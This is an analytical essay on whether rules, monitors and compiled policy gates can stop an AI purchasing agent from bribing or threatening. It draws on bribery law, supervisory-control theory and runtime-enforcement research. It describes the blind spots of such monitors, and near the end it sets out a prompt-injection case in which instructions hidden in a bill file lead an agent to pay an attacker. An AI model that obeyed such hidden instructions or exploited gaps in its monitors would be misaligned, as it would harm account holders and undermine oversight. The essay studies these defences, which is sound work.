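Suppose the damage would cost $80,000. If the consultant would carry out his threat with probability r, refusing costs the firm $80,000r on average, so paying the $5,000 he demands is cheaper whenever r is above 6.25%. But this calculation ignores how he might respond to being paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a coercer, unlike a storm, responds to incentives. If people expect victims to give in, threats become more profitable. Anderson adds that giving in may leave the coercer stronger next time. An agent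 that pays whenever the demand is smaller than the expected damage gives the consultant a reason to return, and after 16 payments the firm has spent as much as the repairs would have cost.

If the firm were known never to pay, the extortionist would lose most of his reason to threaten it. But he might still wreck its crane, perhaps to intimidate his other victims.

In another of Garnett's examples, a customs officer illegally threatens to seize a rich traveller's necktie unless he pays $100. The traveller could easily afford the $110 it would take to replace the tie, but he pays the officer to save a little money and trouble. Garnett concludes that the officer has coerced the traveller in the sense of wronging him, though the traveller was never really in the officer's power. Garnett also calls the $100 a bribe, even though the traveller only got to keep his own tie in return.

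## Bribery

A bribe is something of value given to a person who owes a duty to someone else, in exchange for some use of the recipient's position. A permit officer who takes the building firm's $5,000 for an approval is taking a bribe because he owes that decision to the public, while a merchant who takes the same amount for cement is selling his own goods.

A bribe needn't be money. American statutes refer to "anything of value", and the UK's *Bribery Act 2010* to a "financial or other advantage". The Act's official notes leave the meaning of the latter phrase to the common sense of whoever decides the facts at trial, so there is no list for a program to look up.

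In Britain, the duty needn't be a public one. The UK Act covers anyone whose work others expect to be honest or impartial, or who holds a position of trust, so a supplier's sales manager can be bribed too. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act is narrower and bans bribes to foreign officials, parties and candidates. But it can be hard to tell who is an official. *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, by the U.S. Department of Justice and U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a Malaysian telecoms company whose employees counted as officials because the finance ministry could veto major spending, even though it owned only 43% of the company.

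Lawyers call the exchange a *quid pro quo*. A bribe can be illegal even if it fails. In one of the guide's examples, a company buys an official a holiday in Paris in return for its competitors' confidential bids, and it breaks the law even though it then loses the contract. A good motive is no defense either, as the case of the man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption shows. An offer alone can be enough, so the building firm might break the law as soon as its agent sends the permit officer a message offering a bribe, before there is any payment to block.

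### Paying for a correct decision

What counts as a bribe depends on why bribery is wrong. If it is wrong because it buys a breach of duty, the firm does nothing wrong by paying for a permit that meets every requirement. If it is wrong because the decision is sold at all, the payment is a bribe even when the decision is correct. Garnett calls the customs officer's $100 a bribe, which fits the second account, since the officer already had a duty to leave the necktie alone.

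The UK Bribery Act forbids paying someone to perform a function improperly. It also forbids a payment when the payer knows or believes that accepting it would itself be improper. In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court majority wrote that a bribe corrupts an official act because the official acts for private gain rather than the public good. The majority added that officials can't escape a bribery charge under the statute in that case by showing that they would have made the same decision anyway.

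A program therefore can't rule out bribery by checking that the permit was properly granted or that the payment didn't change the officer's decision. An officer who would have approved the plans without a payment can still take a bribe for approving them.

### Snyder v. United States

James Snyder became mayor of Portage, Indiana, a city of about 38,000 people, in January 2012. He put a friend with little experience of public bidding in charge of the city's bids. According to evidence at his trial, the friend wrote the specifications for two purchases of garbage trucks to favour a local dealership, Great Lakes Peterbilt. The first set required delivery within 150 days, though the city could have saved about $60,000 by accepting a later one. The second helped the dealership sell a truck that had sat on its lot for two winters. During the bidding, Snyder was in contact with the dealership's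 owners but with no other bidders. The city bought five trucks for about $1.1 million.

Shortly after the second contract, Snyder visited the dealership and said, "I need money." He asked for $15,000, and in 2014 the dealership wrote him a cheque for $13,000. Snyder told investigators that the cheque was for consulting on information technology and health insurance. Employees testified that he had never done any consulting, and investigators found no contract, invoice or work product. The dealership's controller said the money had paid for an "inside track".

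Federal prosecutors charged Snyder under section 666 of the federal criminal code. The section covers state and local bodies that receive more than $10,000 a year in federal funds, and makes it a crime for their officials to "corruptly" accept anything of value "intending to be influenced or rewarded" in connection with business worth at least $5,000. The maximum sentence is ten years. The trial judge ordered a new trial on this charge after Snyder's first conviction, and a second jury convicted him in March 2021, according to Ballotpedia's *Snyder v. United States*. The court sentenced him to a year and nine months.

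Snyder argued that section 666 covers only bribes and not *gratuities*, which are rewards for something an official has already done without any earlier agreement. In June 2024 the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion gave six reasons:

- The words "corruptly" and "intending to be influenced" resemble the bribery law for federal officials. The separate law on gratuities to federal officials doesn't require a corrupt state of mind.
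- Congress wrote section 666 in 1984 with language from the gratuities law, and replaced that language two years later.
- The government could identify no other federal provision that bans bribes and gratuities together.
- A school board member could get ten years for a gratuity that would earn a Cabinet secretary at most two.
- State and local governments already set gift rules for their 19 million officials, and a federal ban would override them.
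- The government couldn't say where innocent gifts end. The opinion asks whether a trash collector could accept a $100 doughnut-shop gift card.

The word "rewarded" is a difficulty for this reading. The majority explained that without it, an official who had agreed to a bribe in advance might argue that money paid afterwards couldn't have influenced him. They wrote that the timing of the agreement matters, not the timing of the payment.

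Justice Jackson, dissenting with two other justices, replied that a reward ordinarily includes a thank-you nobody agreed to beforehand. Everyone accepted that the 1984 version had covered gratuities, and Congress had called its later changes "technical and minor". Jackson thought the statute already excluded harmless gifts, since the business must be worth $5,000 and officials must act "corruptly", which she took to mean knowing they are doing wrong. The gratuity cases prosecutors had brought involved people such as a San Francisco building inspector, whose favourite youth sports charity received donations from owners of the properties he was inspecting.

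The Supreme Court didn't decide whether Snyder and the dealership had an earlier agreement. The trial judge had found enough circumstantial evidence for a jury to infer one. Under the majority's reading, the same contracts and the same cheque could have any of these results:

| What lay behind the cheque | Contracts | Cheque | Under section 666 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agreed on a reward before the city awarded the contracts | 2013 | $13,000, 2014 | a bribe |
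| Nobody mentioned money until afterwards | 2013 | $13,000, 2014 | a gratuity, which the section doesn't cover |
| Snyder really did consulting work at a normal fee | 2013 | $13,000, 2014 | ordinary pay, which the section exempts |

The building firm's thank-you to the official who passed its site belongs in the second row. But if the firm sent her $5,000 after every inspection, she might come to expect the money, and by the fourth inspection the two sides might have an unspoken agreement. A program applying section 666 would have to determine when that agreement began.

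### The same payment under other laws

In the United States, a gratuity that section 666 allows may still break another rule. Federal officials face up to two years in prison for accepting a payment "for or because of" an official act. Colorado caps gifts to its officials at $75 and Massachusetts at $50, while towns in Indiana have set limits from $50 to $300.

The UK Act might also forbid the thank-you. Even if the official passed the site on the merits, and the firm therefore isn't rewarding improper conduct, the payment is an offence if the firm knows she is expected to refuse it. The standard is what a reasonable person in the UK would expect, and that person would probably expect a site inspector to refuse $5,000 from a builder. If she passed a site that she knew was dangerous, rewarding her for it is a crime even if nobody had mentioned money beforehand. If the truck specifications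 were rigged as the trial evidence suggested, a British court could probably have convicted Snyder without finding an earlier agreement.

The FCPA and the UK Act differ most clearly on small payments to speed up paperwork. The official FCPA text on govinfo exempts payments made to "expedite or to secure" a "routine governmental action", a term that excludes any decision to award or continue business.

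The Justice Department and the SEC illustrate the exception with a mining company that needs permits for a road. Its local agent makes a small cash payment to a clerk to stamp and file the applications promptly, because filing has taken three months when the agent hasn't paid. The clerk has no discretion once the company has paid the filing fee, so the FCPA allows the payment. The agent later pays the director of the environment department to approve a route through a protected wetland, which saves the company $1 million. This second payment is a bribe because the director has discretion and the payment is meant to make him misuse it.

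The UK Act has no such exception. A British company that paid the same clerk to gain a business advantage could commit an offence unless the written law of the clerk's country allowed the payment to influence him. Norton Rose Fulbright's *New DOJ FCPA guidance focused on vindicating US interests abroad* notes that many other countries' laws also lack the exception. The clerk's own country may well forbid the payment too, in which case the American company complies with the FCPA but breaks local law.

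Local custom is not an excuse under either law. In one FCPA case, a defendant pointed out that Azerbaijan didn't punish people who voluntarily reported the bribes they had paid. The court held that this didn't make the bribes legal.

The United States has become more selective in enforcing the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA). President Trump paused most new FCPA cases in February 2025. That June, the U.S. Department of Justice told prosecutors in its *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025) to concentrate on matters such as cartels, harm to American companies and substantial bribes, and not on low-value business courtesies. The deputy attorney general repeated the instruction about courtesies in December but didn't say what counted as "low-dollar", according to Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). Nephew argues in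 *A Year Later* (2026) that the pause and staff cuts have weakened enforcement.

Prosecutors are still bringing cases. In October 2026 a former sales manager at an aircraft maintenance company pleaded guilty to conspiring to bribe officials in Latin America, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) reports that in November the Justice Department announced its first case under a newer law against foreign officials who demand bribes. A firm that loosened its agent's rules to match current priorities would still be breaking the law, and would have to change them again when the priorities changed.

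### What the ledger leaves out

Many bribes appear in company accounts as ordinary expenses. The Justice Department and SEC guide describes several, and in each case the fact that made the payment a bribe was outside the accounts.

The first question about a consultancy fee is whether anyone did the work. A New Jersey telecoms company recorded some of its spending on trips for Chinese officials as "consulting fees". But a contract for real work can still be part of a bribe if an official gave something in return for it.

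The purpose of a trip helps determine whether hospitality is a bribe. The same company paid for about 315 trips, supposedly for training and factory inspections. On many of them, the officials spent little or no time at the company's facilities and visited places such as Disney World and the Grand Canyon. Under the guide, a company could fly officials to Michigan in business class to inspect a plant there, and even take them to a baseball game. Paying for the officials and their spouses to spend a week in Las Vegas, where the company has no plant, would almost certainly be illegal.

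A donation can be a bribe even if the charity is genuine. A pharmaceutical company gave money to a small charity that restored castles. The charity's head was a government official who could send business to the company, and internal documents described the payments as "dues" for his help.

When a company hires an official's relative, the payroll shows a salary but not the family connection or the reason for the job. A Swiss bank's Hong Kong subsidiary hired and promoted the children of Chinese officials to win business from their parents. The bank paid a $47 million criminal fine and gave up about $30 million more.

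When a company pays through an intermediary, the deciding facts are what the intermediary did with the money and what the company knew. Two financial firms paid a sales agent over $90 million in commissions to win business in Libya, and the agent used some of it to bribe officials. Deliberately avoiding the facts is no defence under the FCPA, because a company "knows" about such a bribe if it is aware of a high probability that one will be paid, unless it actually believes otherwise.

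In a more recent case, customs brokers paid over $400,000 in bribes to Mexican officials on behalf of Scoular, a company shipping goods across the border. McBride recounts in *The State Of FCPA Enforcement* that the brokers billed the company for "reinspection" charges. Scoular agreed in July 2026 to pay more than $10 million in penalties.

### Turning the ban into rules

Companies have a legal reason to write rules that staff and software can check. Under the UK Act, a company can be guilty if someone who performs services for it pays a bribe to win it business or a business advantage, even if nobody in management knew. It can defend itself by proving that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. If the building firm did business in the UK, it could need this defence because its consultant bribed his brother.

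The simplest rule is a gift limit. A shield can enforce it because it works like the firm's budget rule, but with a separate yearly budget for each official. According to the Justice Department and the SEC, many larger companies have automated gift approval, with limits per gift and per year.

A limit of $100 would stop the $5,000 thank-you if the agent had to record it as a gift to the official rather than a fee to the consultant. Portage had limits on gifts from city contractors, but the city never disciplined Snyder, who said the money was pay. A limit would also miss small bribes, such as a $40 bottle of wine promised in return for a favourable inspection, and may block a wedding present that the law would allow.

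Registers of officials and their relatives deal with some of these gaps. If the firm has recorded that the consultant is the permit officer's brother, software can hold every payment to him for review, including the one for the soil survey. But a register misses anyone who isn't listed in it. One FCPA defendant paid the bills of an official's cousin and close friend, neither of whom would have appeared on a list of parents, siblings and children.

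Companies also check intermediaries before hiring them. Some of the warning signs in the guide are facts that a program could look up, such as a request for payment to an offshore account or a consultant who works in a different line of business. Others, such as "excessive" commissions and "vaguely described" services, require judgment. An intermediary can pass every check and pay a bribe a year later, so companies also need to check individual payments after approval. If Scoular had required an official receipt for each reinspection charge, it might have discovered what the brokers were doing.

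The guide suggests five questions about donations. A program could often answer two of them from records: whether the gift follows company policy, and whether an official is connected with the charity. The castle donations would have failed both, because the company's policy generally limited donations to healthcare and an official was connected with the charity. Messages may show whether an official asked for the money. The other two questions, what the payment is for and whether it depends on receiving business, are close to asking whether it is a bribe.

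Suppose the building firm pays consultants only after an engineer confirms that they did the work and charged a normal price. This rule would allow the soil survey and stop the other three payments, as long as the engineer is honest. It would also let the firm pay for a good, fairly priced survey that it ordered from the consultant because his brother promised a permit in return.

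## Whether a formal predicate can express these prohibitions

The bribe and the soil survey have identical entries in the building firm's payment log, so no predicate on the log can distinguish them. The same is true of any record, however detailed, if two situations share it and the act is forbidden in only one of them. Shields, action masks and cost functions all compute their outputs from the record, so in such cases none of them can mark every forbidden act without also marking permitted ones.

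Randomising the decision doesn't help when a bribe and an honest payment produce the same record. A mechanism that blocks payments with that record with probability p lets the bribe through with probability 1 − p and blocks the honest payment with probability p, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

Control theorists have turned this argument into a precise condition. They study supervisors, which, like shields, prevent some of the events a machine could otherwise produce. Two histories are "lookalikes" if they are identical once we erase the events the supervisor can't observe. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, explain that for a supervisor to enforce a rule exactly, the rule must be *observable*, meaning that it treats each possible next event the same way after any two lookalike histories that have complied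 so far. The rule must also be *controllable*, meaning that it never requires the supervisor to prevent an event it can't prevent. Together, the two conditions are necessary and sufficient, and Miao, Komenda and colleagues (2026) still start from this result in *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*.

In the firm's case, one history contains an order for a survey, and another contains the same order and the dinner at which the brothers agreed on the permit. If we erase the dinner, the two histories are identical. The rule allows the $5,000 payment after the first and forbids it after the second, so the rule isn't observable and no supervisor can enforce it exactly.

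A hidden fact causes this problem only if it could change the verdict. *Supervisor Localization of Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2015) describes how a supervisor's decision depends on its "uncertainty set", the set of states that fit what it has observed. If the brothers might have met at either of two restaurants, the set contains both possibilities, but the verdict on the payment is the same for each.

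### What a monitor can learn from one history

For some rules, even a complete history isn't enough. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. The proof follows from what they can observe:

- The monitor observes one execution, so the rule must be a test that each execution passes or fails by itself.
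- It can't observe the future. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will repair it.
- It has to reject a bad execution after a finite number of steps.

Any rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property. In one of Schneider's examples, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't guarantee delivery, because the seller can do nothing.

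A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a ban on logging in too soon after a failure, because it can block the login. It can't ensure that every request gets a delivery within three units of time, because it can't stop time from passing. Similarly, the firm's software can stop a payment to the consultant but not the consultant's payment to an official. To keep the firm's money from ever reaching an official, it would have to block every payment that someone might pass on.

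Under Schneider's theorem, execution monitors can enforce only safety properties. "Never bribe" is a safety property of the full history if a bribe is defined as a payment made under an agreement to exchange it for a decision. Once both the agreement and the payment have happened, no later event can undo the violation. The difficulty is that the monitor may not have observed the agreement.

Schneider's example of a rule that isn't a safety property is a restriction on *information flow*, meaning what someone can infer about a secret by watching a system. Suppose one screen always shows 7 and another shows a secret number. Only the second screen reveals the secret, but when the secret is 7, both executions look the same. Telling the two systems apart requires comparing their other possible executions.

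The causal test of intent and the baseline test for threats resemble information flow in this respect, because both can depend on an execution that didn't happen. The causal test depends on whether the agent would still have paid if the permit had been guaranteed. The baseline test may depend on whether the agent would have posted its bad review if it had never asked for a discount.

Watching many runs may not answer these questions. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both treatments 80% survive, so we can't distinguish them by their survival rates. But 10% of patients given the second treatment die when they would have lived without it, and the first treatment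 causes no such deaths.

To calculate that 10%, Richens and colleagues need a causal model of what would have happened to each patient otherwise. They also have to choose a default for the comparison, such as no treatment, a placebo or what doctors usually do. A program that classified threats would also need a baseline and a causal model of what the agent would have done without making its demand.

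### Giving the monitor a model

Schneider's definition excludes mechanisms that have information about alternative executions, and he left open how much more such mechanisms could enforce. A shield has a model of the environment, so his theorem doesn't limit what shields can enforce. But a shield would also need a model of the agent to test for intent.

Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, show how a monitor can use such a model. One of their examples is a secrecy rule, which requires every execution to look, to members of the public, like some execution that started in a non-secret state. A monitor that only observes the system can never report a violation, because a matching execution might still occur later. Chalupa and colleagues therefore give the monitor a *generator*, a function that constructs possible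 executions. The generator must cover every execution that could start in a non-secret state, but it may also include executions that never occur in practice. If none of them matches the observed execution, the monitor can report a violation at once.

The firm's monitor could use a copy of the purchasing agent as the generator and rerun it with the permit guaranteed. This avoids Schneider's limit, but the monitor's verdict depends on whether the simulated permit office is realistic and whether the copy treats the guarantee as real.

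### Rules about several histories

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a general theory of rules like the one on information flow. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable executions, while a *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable *sets* of executions, so it can place conditions on how executions relate to one another. For example, a company might promise that its average response time over all executions will be under a second. A single slow response doesn't break this promise by itself, because the average also depends on how fast the other responses were.

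Designers write rules for shields in a temporal logic whose formulas each refer to a single run. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) extends this logic so that a formula can refer to several runs at once. The firm could then write a rule against favouritism that requires the agent to make the same payments in any two runs that differ only in whether the consultant is related to the permit officer.

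Two runs are enough to prove that the agent has broken this rule. Clarkson and Schneider call such rules 2-safety hyperproperties, and show that if k runs are enough to prove any violation of a rule, the rule is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. The firm could therefore run two copies of its agent in a simulator, tell only one that the consultant and the officer are brothers, and hold the payment if their outputs differ.

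The formula would flag an agent that pays the consultant because of his brother, but it would also flag one that refuses to hire him for the same reason, as a careful buyer might. An agent that would bribe any officer through any consultant would pass, because the formula only requires the agent to ignore family ties.

Enforcing hyperproperties on live transactions is harder. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) studies a mechanism that corrects a system's outputs. In one example, a service helps two parties exchange signatures on a contract, and Bob must never be able to obtain Alice's signature when Alice couldn't obtain his. If a known number of sessions run in parallel, the mechanism can compute its corrections by solving a game, much as a shield does. If sessions come one after another without limit, no algorithm can solve the problem in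 general, although the paper gives algorithms for restricted versions, including one for safety properties. The firm's permits come one after another, which is a reason to compare simulated copies instead.

### Holding payments back

Schneider's monitors can only stop a program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses *edit automata*, which can also suppress a program's actions and insert others. An edit automaton can hold back the program's actions until the whole sequence is known to be acceptable, while the program continues as if they had taken effect.

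An edit automaton can hold an action and release it later, so it can enforce rules that a program may break for a while, provided the program keeps coming back into compliance. Ligatti and colleagues call these *infinite renewal properties*, meaning that an endless execution is valid exactly when infinitely many of its initial stretches are valid. Suppose the firm requires every payment to have a matching survey report by the time the job closes. A payment made before its report breaks the rule until the report arrives. Schneider's monitor would have to stop the agent at the payment, whereas an edit automaton could hold the money and release it when the report arrived.

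An edit automaton still observes only one execution, so it can't enforce rules about what would have happened otherwise. It also can't hold back an action whose consequences it needs to observe. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, the monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether the email should have gone out. Similarly, if the agent writes an ambiguous message to the permit officer, the firm can't wait to find out whether he reads it as an offer, because it may already have committed an offence by the time he answers.

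*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) sorts actions by whether a monitor can insert them, suppress them, do both or neither. In this scheme, the monitor can suppress an email but can't insert one.

### Enlarging the record

The firm can answer the argument from identical records by recording more, such as messages, calendars and the agent's written reasoning. Each addition distinguishes some of the cases whose records were identical. Since a corrupt agreement is an event, a large enough record would always include it, but that record might have to cover every conversation the brothers ever have.

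The firm can keep a much fuller record when the intent in question is the agent's own. It can store the agent's program, everything the agent has read and the random numbers it used. If two situations match in all of these, the agent performs the same computation in both, so it can hardly intend a bribe in one and an honest purchase in the other. The argument from identical records therefore fails here, and some function of this record marks exactly the payments that the agent intends as bribes.

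We can know that such a function exists without knowing how to write it. The causal test is a candidate, but its result depends on how the modeller represents the situation, so two competent modellers could run the same stored agent and reach different verdicts.

None of this applies to the consultant either, because nobody can rerun him. If the ban covers his intent or his agreement with his brother, some permitted and prohibited situations will still look the same, however much the firm records about its own software.

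### Enforcing a stricter rule

The firm could enforce a rule that forbids more than bribery. Schneider points out that a monitor enforces a rule whenever it enforces a stricter one, but that the stricter rule may block acceptable executions. At the extreme, a rule that permits nothing prevents every violation. Gift limits and a ban on hiring officials' relatives are more moderate examples.

How much the firm loses by refusing to hire the officer's brother depends on who else it could hire. It loses little in a city with ten soil surveyors, but it may be unable to build in a town where he is the only one.

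There may also be no single best stricter rule. Suppose the firm wants never to pay a consultant who has been in contact with the permit office. It can withhold his accreditation, without which the office won't see him. Once he has it, though, the firm can't find out whether he has used it. The firm could then:

- accredit him and never pay him, or
- pay him for surveys and never accredit him.

The firm can enforce either policy, and each allows something that the other forbids. But if the firm permits everything that either policy permits, it may end up paying the consultant after a visit to the office. Cai and colleagues show more generally that combining two observable rules can produce a rule that isn't observable, so there may be no largest enforceable rule. They propose a stronger condition that guarantees a largest rule, though that rule can forbid more than necessary. Without that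 condition, someone has to choose between the consultant's two jobs.

For hyperproperties, tightening the rules can even cause a violation. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If we remove the fixed outputs 0 and 1, the system does nothing it couldn't do before, but it now always reveals the secret. The same could happen to a firm that wanted its range of possible suppliers not to depend on who the permit officer was. A shield that blocked some suppliers for unrelated reasons might leave only the officer's brother, and the range would then depend on the officer.

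### Rules about what counts as a bribe

A more philosophical reply draws on John Searle, who argued in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) that people create social facts through rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For instance, paper notes from the right printing works count as money in the United States. A bribery statute seems to have this form too, since it lists the conditions under which a payment counts as a bribe. A programmer could try to copy those conditions into a predicate.

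A formal predicate works when its conditions are facts that someone records. A firm can decide that any payment above $100 to a person on its register of officials counts as a gift that needs approval. But the conditions in bribery law also include other social facts. The definitions in the UK Bribery Act ultimately depend on what a reasonable person would expect of an official, which someone has to judge.

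H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that drafters could not add enough definitions to a rule to remove the need for judgment. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly applies to an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it applies to a child's electric toy car. The rule's makers may never have thought about toy cars, so they never decided whether the peace of the park mattered more than the children's fun. Hart called this *open texture*: general words have clear central cases, but unforeseen circumstances will always produce doubtful ones that someone has to decide.

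Someone still has to decide the unclear cases when a rule is written as a formal predicate. A program can return true or false when asked whether a toy car is a vehicle, but only because a programmer has already decided, perhaps without noticing. The judges in *Snyder* disagreed about the word "rewarded", and a programmer who had coded the statute a year earlier would have had to choose between their readings.

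According to Searle's theory, social facts last only as long as people collectively accept them, so a predicate that matches today's idea of an improper gift may not match the idea people have in ten years.

Even where the meaning of a word is settled, a predicate can miss cases. Schneider discusses a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if the predicate "send" is true for every way of sending a message, including obscure ones deep inside the system. Similarly, the firm's predicate for "pay" would have to cover a donation to an official's favourite charity and a job for her son.

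### Bribes and pedestrians

If the argument from identical records works against a predicate for bribes, it seems to work against one for pedestrians as well. A camera may produce the same image of a person and of a shop mannequin, and a child behind a parked van may not appear in the image at all. So no function of the camera's output identifies every pedestrian and nothing else. Engineers still train a classifier to help cars avoid pedestrians, accept that it makes mistakes, and try to reduce them.

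This objection is correct but incomplete. The argument shows only that no predicate on the record is perfect, and the same is true of almost everything a machine has to recognise in the physical world. Bribery is different because there may be no agreed fact against which to count the mistakes.

Anyone can tell whether a figure in the street is a person or a mannequin by walking over and looking. Engineers can therefore collect thousands of street scenes, establish what was there, and calculate how often the classifier missed a person and how often it braked for a mannequin. They can then decide whether those rates are good enough.

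Some disputes about bribery are like this. The brothers know whether they made a deal, and an investigator might find out. The firm could then check its classifier against the investigator's findings, but mostly for bribes that someone had discovered. If the classifier also tends to miss the bribes that investigators miss, the measured miss rate will be too low.

In other disputes, people disagree even when they all know what happened. The judges in *Snyder* would have disagreed about a payment made purely as thanks however much evidence they had. People who knew every detail of the supplier's bad review could disagree about whether the agent was entitled to use it as leverage.

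Suppose two experienced lawyers each label 1,000 payments as bribes or not, and disagree about 60. If a classifier disagrees with the first lawyer about 30 payments, its error rate against that lawyer's labels is 3%. Against the second lawyer's labels, it could be anything from 3% to 9%, depending on how many of those 30 payments are among the 60 the lawyers disagree about. The firm can't find out which figure is right by collecting more data, so it has to decide whose labels to use.

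Kaptein and colleagues have the same problem with their function for the probability that an agent's next action breaks a rule. Someone has to compare the function's outputs with labelled past cases before an output of 0.7 can mean a 70% chance of a violation. Kaptein and colleagues say that there aren't yet enough such cases, and that people must first agree on what counts as a violation. In the commercial system they describe, the scores indicate how serious a concern is and don't yet represent probabilities.

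Bribes differ from pedestrians only in degree, because both categories have clear and doubtful cases. People might disagree about whether a child on a scooter is a pedestrian, but hardly anyone would dispute that cash for a permit is a bribe. The firm can measure its error rate on payments that nearly everyone would classify the same way, as long as it doesn't assume the same rate for doubtful payments.

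### How much of the argument survives

The argument from identical records holds wherever a ban depends on facts that the mechanism can't record. How much of a problem remains after the firm enlarges the record depends on the ban:

| Ban | Could the firm record the deciding facts? | What would someone still have to judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending more than $18,000 | Yes | What counts as spending, once and in advance |
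| Paying under a corrupt agreement | Only if it could record private conversations | Whether hints and favours amount to an agreement |
| The agent paying in order to sway an official | Yes, if it can store and rerun the agent | Which causal model and which alternatives to use |
| The agent threatening a supplier | Partly: the message, and what the agent would have done otherwise | What the supplier is entitled to |

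The missing definition is a bigger obstacle than the missing facts when the firm judges the agent's own conduct, but for deals between other people it lacks both. The firm can still use a formal predicate to guarantee compliance with a stricter rule written in terms of its own records, such as never paying anyone on its register of officials' relatives. If it wants to forbid bribery itself and still buy its soil surveys, some of its labels will be wrong, and it will have to choose whose judgment decides the disputed payments.

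## Written policies turned into formal rules

If the building firm has a written purchasing policy, it can paste the policy into the agent's instructions and rely on the agent to obey it, or have an engineer or a language model translate it into formal rules before the agent starts work. A program called a *gate* then applies those rules to each *tool call*, a structured request such as "send $5,000 to this account". The gate runs no language model and always gives the same answer to the same input. Nearly all the interpretation happens during the translation, when someone can still check it.

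### From a policy to a gate

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that works in four passes:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It has to pick each rule's condition from a fixed list, with entries such as "the user hasn't confirmed" and "the ticket is basic economy".
3. A program checks whether each proposed rule can work with the agent's tools, and repairs or rejects those that can't. The model's answers vary, so the compiler collects five sets of proposals and keeps only the rules that most of them contain.
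4. The program writes the remaining rules to a file that the gate loads, along with the policy sentence behind each one.

A person has to list the conditions beforehand and write the code that evaluates them. The language model only matches clauses to conditions and tools.

A rule can be a prohibition, which blocks a tool while its condition holds, or a precondition, which blocks the tool until its condition holds. When a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call but a prohibition lets it through, so the compiler uses preconditions by default for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

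Yu and colleagues tested the compiler on the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The model generated 79 candidate rules for the airline policy and 53 for the retail policy. The third pass repaired or rejected 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones because they couldn't work as written. For example, the retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate customers. After the compiler merged duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate trial with all the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not have worked.

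A rule can run correctly and still misstate the policy. One telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler produced nearly the opposite, a rule against requesting payment while a bill was overdue, and that rule passed every check. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations through the gate. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations where the agent had completed its task. The replay didn't catch an airline rule that blocks some cabin upgrades the policy allows.

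Replaying old conversations works if success in them is a sign of good conduct. If the building firm had got its earlier permits quickly by paying bribes, each bribe that a new rule blocked would count in the replay as evidence against the rule.

### How much the gate prevented

When the gate runs, it uses only facts from tool results and the user's own messages. If the agent claims that the customer has approved a refund, the gate ignores the claim.

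With the gate, the share of the agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for airline bookings and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. Most of the calls the gate blocked lacked the customer's confirmation. The airline agent made 116 changes with the gate, compared with 353 without it, but the share of tasks it completed rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. Many of the changes it no longer made had been mistakes. The retail agent completed 50.2% of its tasks with the gate and 52.4% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

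These violation rates come from a separate, handwritten checker with 16 rules for the airline and 11 for the retailer, so they measure compliance with those rules, not with the whole policy. The retail checker originally had nine rules, and an audit found that it missed refunds to the wrong card and exchanges of an item for itself. When Yu and colleagues added rules for these, the retail violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour had not changed. In the same audit, a language model that read the full policy flagged 14 of 100 changes that the checker had passed, under clauses the checker had no rule for. The compiler also has gaps, as it found candidate rules in only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retail policy's 12.

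### A bribe to a known payee

Yu and colleagues also tested the gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. In one of its banking tasks, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the file with the bill contains an instruction to send money to the attacker. AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one. Its main rule on payments allows money to go only to people whom the account holder has named in the conversation or who already appear in the account's transaction history.

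The gate cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to zero (0 of 288), even though the agent often tried to pay the attacker. The rule works because a thief usually needs the money to go to a new account.

A bribe, by contrast, goes to someone the payer has chosen. Once the building firm has paid the consultant for a soil survey, he is in its transaction history, so the rule allows the permit bribe, the thank-you and the payment under threat. If he is new and the manager hasn't named him, the rule blocks all four payments, including the one for the survey. Either way, it treats the honest payment and the bribe alike, because it checks only who receives the money, not what the money is for.

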